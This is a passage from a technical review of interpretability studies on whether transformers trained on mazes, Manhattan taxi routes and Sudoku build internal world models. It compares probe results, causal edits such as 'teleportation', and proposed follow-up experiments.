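All three meet the "emergent" condition because the outputs omit much of the information. A list of legal moves does not show who owns every disc. In the 3×3 example, the correct path directly shows six connections, but not the other two or any of the four walls.

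Terry's features fail the "learned" condition because a simple linear rule can recognise a connection from the raw tokens. The rule for a connection between cells *a* and *b* gives one point for each of the two cells before the semicolon that is *a* or *b*, and a total of two means the connection is present. At a single semicolon, then, a readout from the prompt can do everything that the readout from the model's vector does.

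Of the three models, only Othello-GPT has a board representation that clearly meets every condition. Terry's features affect the path but add little information beyond what is in the prompt. The map in jirpy probably adds more, but no causal test of it has been published.

### The best reply

The objection is much weaker for the list as a whole, because knowing which cells occur in it is not enough to solve a maze. Two 3×3 mazes show why. Both contain these six connections, which lead from (0,1) around the edge to (1,0):

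```
(0,1)-(0,2)   (0,2)-(1,2)   (1,2)-(2,2)
(2,2)-(2,1)   (2,1)-(2,0)   (2,0)-(1,0)
```

Each maze has two more:

| Maze | Other connections | Path from (0,0) to (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0)-(0,1) and (1,0)-(1,1) | Six steps, starting to the right |
| B | (0,0)-(1,0) and (0,1)-(1,1) | Two steps, starting downwards |

Each cell occurs equally often in the two mazes' adjacency lists. Because the order of the entries and of the cells within them is random, each cell is also equally likely to appear at any given position in either list. A linear rule that adds up a weight for each token at each position therefore gives both mazes the same average score. No such rule can separate all the lists for A from all the lists for B, so it cannot reliably choose the first step. The model has to take account of which cells are paired in an entry, and the connectivity heads combine the cells in each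 pair.

In their framework, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest treating the vectors of all tokens at one layer as a transformer's internal state. A readout could then add up the strength of each connection's feature over all the semicolons. The total would be positive if the maze had that connection and zero if there was a wall, so the totals would give a complete map. A linear readout of the raw prompt could not produce this map, as mazes A and B show. The edits to Terry also fit this view well because they change vectors across a single layer, whereas the Othello edits change the latest move's vector in several layers.

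This reply does not rule out that the SAE, rather than the model, combined the two cells into a connection. An SAE's encoder applies ReLU, which is nonlinear. Even if the vector at a semicolon were only the sum of one pattern for the even cell and another for the odd cell, an SAE could learn a feature that activates only when both patterns are present, because its training penalizes one active feature less than two. The close match between Stan's features and the sum of what its heads write is compatible with this possibility.

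To check, a researcher could add up the raw vectors at all the semicolons after the first layer and train a linear probe to distinguish maze A from maze B. If the vectors contain only separate patterns for cells, the sums should be nearly the same and the probe should do little better than chance. If the probe succeeds, the first layer has encoded the pairs. Even if it fails, the semicolon vectors could still be useful to the model, because each holds both cells, so a later head could look up one and retrieve the other.

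This difficulty is smaller for jirpy's map, because linear probes can decode the walls from a single vector without an SAE. A suitable baseline would be the accuracy of a probe given only the number of times each cell occurs in the list. That baseline should be higher than the 65% from constant guesses on full 6×6 tree mazes, because a cell that occurs often must have many connections. The difference between the baseline and jirpy's probe accuracy would measure how much the model had computed about which cells are connected.

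The route is the part of the maze task that most clearly goes beyond the prompt. Othello-GPT has no target, and all legal moves are equally correct, so it never has to use its board representation to plan. When an added connection changes Terry's path, the later layers have used that connection together with others to reach a particular target. The edit shows that this computation depends on the connection features, but not what the model computes from them.

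A representation of the route would be a better counterpart to the Othello board than a representation of single connections. Researchers could probe the vector at PATH_START for whether a cell several steps from the origin lies on the correct path. A linear readout of the prompt could not reliably supply the answer, and the next token would not reveal it. If the probe succeeded and editing the representation changed the generated path, the representation would meet the same conditions as Othello-GPT's board and show that the model had planned ahead.

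## Comparison with transformers trained on taxi routes and Sudoku

A maze model receives a new map in every prompt, whereas a model trained on taxi routes through one city receives no map and has to learn the streets from the routes and store them in its weights. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such models on Manhattan and concluded that the models' maps were incoherent. A reanalysis in September 2026 found a nearly complete map inside one of the same models, which suggests that a model can take impossible turns even when its map is good.

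### One map, stored in the weights

Vafa and colleagues generated routes on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence consists of the origin and destination, the turns as compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. One training set contained shortest paths, another shortest paths on a map with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third random walks. The random-walk set was the largest, with 91 million routes compared with 2.9 million in the shortest-path set.

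A maze path lists every cell it visits, so the last token always gives the current position. A taxi route names only its start and end points, so the model has to work out where the taxi is after a series of turns, much as Othello-GPT has to work out who owns each disc. The taxi prompts also don't describe the streets, so the objection that the maze features only restate the prompt does not apply to any map of Manhattan the model learns.

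### Why the map seemed incoherent

The taxi models passed the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and linear probes identified the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model's legal next moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It makes illegal moves only in longer sequences, after a column fills up.

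They therefore compared longer continuations. In their compression test, two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, so any continuation that is possible after one is possible after the other. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route and checked whether the model gave every token in them a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if any of the 30 continuations failed this check.

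The distinction test uses two routes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that lead to different situations. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are possible after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂, and let *L*(*s*) be the continuations that the model accepts after route *s*. Recall is the share of *B* that the model tells apart:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2))|}{|B|}$$

Precision is the share of the differences drawn by the model that really exist. On all these measures, a perfect map would score 1.

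| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different situations almost perfectly but failed half the compression tests. The model passed all of them when Vafa and colleagues checked only the next turn instead of whole continuations.

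The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a generated route required one. The random-walk model's map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. The researchers then randomly corrupted correct routes to match the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model was not simply making occasional mistakes while using a correct map.

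Detours also caused errors. When the researchers replaced 75% of the random-walk model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid. The models trained on shortest paths produced almost no valid routes once 10% of their turns were detours.

### The map inside the random-walk model

All these tests evaluate the map through the model's output. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal vectors of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors from many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. The resulting direction is the intersection's feature. They then identified intersections on new rides by matching each layer 18 vector to the closest average, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

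The features also contain information about the streets. The researchers converted each feature directly into predictions for the next token, and for 99.4% of intersections this gave exactly the legal turns. They also trained a probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. At intersections left out of the training data, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns, compared with 0.03% when the training answers were shuffled.

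*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) repeats the warning that probes can make an unsound world model look sound. Beckmann and colleagues addressed this problem with an edit they call teleportation. They chose two intersections, *X* and *T*, that were each one turn away from the destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at *X*, they changed the vector at layer 11 to

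$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where *u_T* and *u_X* are the features of the two intersections. If the model uses them to locate the taxi, it should now choose the turn that leads from *T* to the destination. It did so in 93.0% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8.0% for random intersection features and none without an edit.

The team used the same 200 scenes to choose the layer and strength of the edit, so 93.0% may be slightly too high. A larger test over 24,877 scenes largely removes this concern, since the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections the team could test.

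Edits using directions from linear probes worked in at most 59.0% of scenes. In the shortest-path model, probes read positions more accurately than the averaged features did (92.3% against 53.9%), but probe edits worked less often (20.5% against 35.5%). This suggests another reason why probe edits may have failed in earlier maze models, since the direction that reads a fact most accurately need not be the best one for changing it, even if the model uses that fact.

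### Keeping track of position and heading for the goal

The taxi model carries forward a running estimate of its position from the vectors at recent turns, rather than recomputing it from the whole list of turns at each step. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all earlier turns on rides of 27 to 34 moves, they could read the current intersection with only 14.8% accuracy, down from 99.8%. Keeping this information for just the last six turns restored the accuracy to 91.7%.

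The model chooses among the legal turns using a separate signal for the direction of the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. They grouped vectors by the bearing from the taxi to its destination and found a plane in which a vector's angle follows that bearing. Setting the angle by hand made the taxi travel in the chosen direction, with a median error of 18.1° over 12 moves.

Removing the compass left the model able to follow Manhattan's streets but usually unable to reach distant destinations. For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of turns remained legal. Removing a random plane had no such effect.

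The model also has a direction that controls how indirect its routes are. It was trained on random walks, so its routes to the destination are normally 3.72 times as long as the shortest path. Editing this direction reduced that to 1.26 times, although slightly fewer rides ended at the destination. The long routes therefore came partly from the training data and do not show that the model lacked the information to take shorter ones.

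### How a good map can produce illegal turns

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to superposition. About 4,500 overlapping intersection features share a small part of the model's 1,600-dimensional space, and the angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48.1°.

A little geometry shows how this can cause mistakes. Let *s* be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, *r* the rest of the vector, and θ the angle between the true feature and a wrong one, *u_n*. If both features have length 1 and *r* is perpendicular to the true one, the wrong intersection scores higher when

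$$r \cdot u_n > s\,(1 - \cos\theta)$$

At 48.1°, the right-hand side is about a third of *s*. In slips from which the model recovered, *s* was typically about 360, so noise along the neighbour's direction had to exceed roughly 120. In the most severe failures, *s* was typically about 171, so the threshold fell to 57. Noise in the slips with recovery was typically 56, and with thousands of wrong features, some will have more noise than that.

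Most of the model's mistakes about which intersection it is at do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar features. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. For 91% of intersections, the feature was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to the average for any other group. If the model confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next turn will still be legal, and the positions it stored at recent turns can help it recover. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal for the correct intersection is so weak that the model mistakes it for one with different legal turns.

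The signal is weakest late in a ride when the destination is still far away. The random walks in the training data rarely reached this situation, but the routes used to draw the maps often did, because their destinations were typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with 9 for the random walks. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 moves from the destination made up 5.4% of the test but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal turns. Repeated detours also put the taxi in this situation.

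The compression test seems to measure much the same problem. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, and the model had the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. When they kept the routes fixed but lengthened the continuations by moving the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The failures therefore arose mostly during the continuations, and did not show that the model had the wrong starting position.

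To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature after every move:

| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

Making the position signal clearer prevented about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, which is strong evidence that the map was usable before the edit. It removed much less of the shortfall on the other two tests. The edit may be too simple to repair every kind of interference, or those tests may also expose other weaknesses.

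### How much of the original verdict survives

The two studies partly answer different questions. Vafa and colleagues judge whether a transformer has recovered a world model by its output, which must allow every valid route and no invalid one. The random-walk model fails that standard, however good its internal map is. The standard is relevant to anyone who wants reliable directions, but repairing the model requires knowing whether the fault is in the map or in how the model uses it.

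The reanalysis also found that the two models trained on shortest paths had poor maps, though both had a working goal compass. Only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model, and 17.1% in the model trained on altered shortest paths, could be read with 90% accuracy. The reanalysis doesn't fully explain the tangled drawings either, because Vafa and colleagues obtained similar ones when they chose origins and destinations as in training, where long trips should be much less common.

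Some of the random-walk model's unreliability may come from too little training. Vafa and colleagues trained it for one pass through the data, but *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that one pass is generally not enough and uses six. Beckmann and colleagues examined one of these longer-trained models, which is only 384 numbers wide. Its intersections were as readable as the large model's, but it made about a third as many localization mistakes and took an illegal turn on 3.3% of rides, compared with 8.5% for the large model.

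The training objective may help as well. The best-scoring model in the comparison also learned to predict its own next internal vector. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the same taxi task after training models to predict several tokens at once.

### Map, position and route in a maze

In the taxi model, researchers have separately edited the position on the map and the signal that guides the route. The interventions on Terry and Stan changed only the map, so they do not show how either model finds its current cell on the map or chooses a branch.

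Finding the current position should be easier in a maze, but the model still has to match the current cell with the right entries in the adjacency list. Hallway's adjacency head plausibly does part of this matching, but that has not been tested. A version of the teleportation edit could test the matching in Terry by replacing the features of the current cell with those of another cell and checking whether the next step is correct for the new position.

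The taxi model's method of choosing a route would not work well in a maze. Manhattan has many alternative routes, so a model can usually make progress by taking a legal street in roughly the right direction. In a tree maze, the only route may first lead away from the target, as it does from (2,1) to (0,0) in the 3×3 example. A maze model that used only the legal moves and the direction of the target would enter a dead end there.

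Such a compass could still explain some of the paths that cross walls, if it sometimes outweighed the signal for legal moves. Researchers could test this in Terry by looking for a signal that encodes the target's direction and removing it. If paths then crossed walls less often and most still reached the target, the compass would be the likely cause.

Researchers could also rerun the mazes Terry failed, somewhat strengthening the feature for each listed connection at that connection's semicolon. If many paths became correct, Terry's record of the maze would have been right but too weak. If the errors remained, they would more likely come from how Terry finds the current cell or chooses the route.

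Researchers looking for a route-choosing mechanism may also need to look beyond the moment of choice. *From Memories to Maps* tested whether a model used the places between its current position and the goal when it selected an action, and found no sign that it relied on this kind of planning in open grids or tree mazes. That model's task differs from Terry's, but the result shows that a model can solve a maze without tracing the path at each decision.

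When Beckmann and colleagues trained a small taxi model from scratch, it learned the legal turns and the direction of the destination well before it could reliably tell intersections apart. After 3,000 training steps, it had the exact set of legal turns for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were readable with 90% accuracy. In jirpy, the readability of walls and maze-solving skill improved together, but measuring only those two quantities could miss similar intermediate stages.

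### Sudoku by rows, columns and boxes

As with mazes, the prompt contains the Sudoku puzzle, while the rules are the same for every puzzle and can be stored in the weights. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (May 2026), Roman Kniazev and Nathanaël Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on the steps of a program that solves these puzzles, including its wrong guesses. Each token places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles completely.

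The researchers first looked for the contents of each cell at the token that closes the list of clues, but linear probes identified them at most 80% of the time. Probes were essentially perfect in the middle layers at detecting whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or 3×3 box (243 facts in all).

These facts are exactly what the rules require. A digit can go into an empty cell only if it is absent from that cell's row, column and box. If *p* is 1 when the digit is present in a group and 0 when it is absent, the digit is allowed when

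$$p_{\text{row}} + p_{\text{column}} + p_{\text{box}} = 0$$

A linear probe can apply this test by adding the three values. Probes for the digits allowed in each cell were also perfect in the middle layers. The three values do not show which digit a filled cell contains. This fits the weaker results for cell contents.

The angles between the probes support this account. If the direction for "this digit is allowed here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one for each group, then two cells that share *k* groups should have directions with a cosine similarity of *k*/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 for cells that share one group and 0.65 for cells that share two, close to the predicted 0.33 and 0.67.

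They then edited the three group directions to indicate that the model's preferred digit was already present. At layer 4, this changed the model's top prediction in more than 99% of cases, and its new choice was legal on the original board in 73%. But the same edit changed at least 95% of predictions even in early layers, before the representation had settled, so some of the effect may be general disruption. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence depends on a single editing method.

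The Sudoku researchers' tests of individual components are more specific. Some attention heads concentrate on one box or on a few rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already present there. When the researchers replaced the output of three such heads with its average, illegal placements became more likely in each head's own region but not in a comparable one. A similar test of hallway's adjacency head would show whether it helps the model avoid walls.

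Kniazev and Fijalkow also found 91 neurons in the last layer, one or two for each cell, that respond when only one digit remains possible in that cell. Disabling the neurons for one cell reduced the probability of the correct placement there by 0.59 and left the score of another forced placement on the same board almost unchanged. No work on the maze models has connected an internal state to a decision as completely. However, a forced placement in a cell depends only on its row, column and box, while the right turn at a fork in a maze may depend on connections many steps away.

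### Connections, intersections and constraint groups

| Model | New in each prompt | Stored in the weights | Main unit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terry and Stan | The maze, origin and target | The grid and a method of solving mazes | A connection between two cells |
| Taxi model, random walks | The origin, destination and turns so far | The streets of Manhattan | An intersection, placed near others with the same legal turns |
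| Sudoku model | The clues and the digits placed so far | The rules | The presence of a digit in a row, column or box |

The Sudoku and taxi models both organise their vectors by what the next move allows. This is easier to establish for them than for the maze models, because their features represent different units from the ones in their prompts. Sudoku tokens name cells, but the clearest features describe groups of cells, and taxi tokens name turns, but the features describe intersections. Each entry in a maze prompt is already a connection, so the maze models' connection features could reflect either what the task requires or the format of the list.

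A maze model also can't use the taxi model's arrangement in the same form. The exits of a Manhattan intersection never change, so training can permanently place it near other intersections with the same exits. A maze's cell (0,0) may open to the right in one prompt and downwards in the next, so a maze model could group cells by their exits only after reading each maze's list.

The search methods may have missed such a grouping, because Spies and colleagues trained their decision trees to find connections and Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained their probes to find walls. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had tested only the contents of cells, they would have found a mediocre map and missed a much clearer one. Some maze models perform well even though probes can't read walls from them. These models might likewise store the set of exits from each cell, or the cells that belong to the same corridor.

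Changing the prompt format would help to show whether the models' features come from the task or from the way the prompt lists connections. Researchers could train one model on the usual connections and another on entries that name a cell followed by all its open neighbours. If both models developed features for single connections, those features would probably reflect what maze solving requires. If the second model instead developed one feature for each cell and its set of exits, the features found in Terry and Stan would be due more to the prompt format than to the task.
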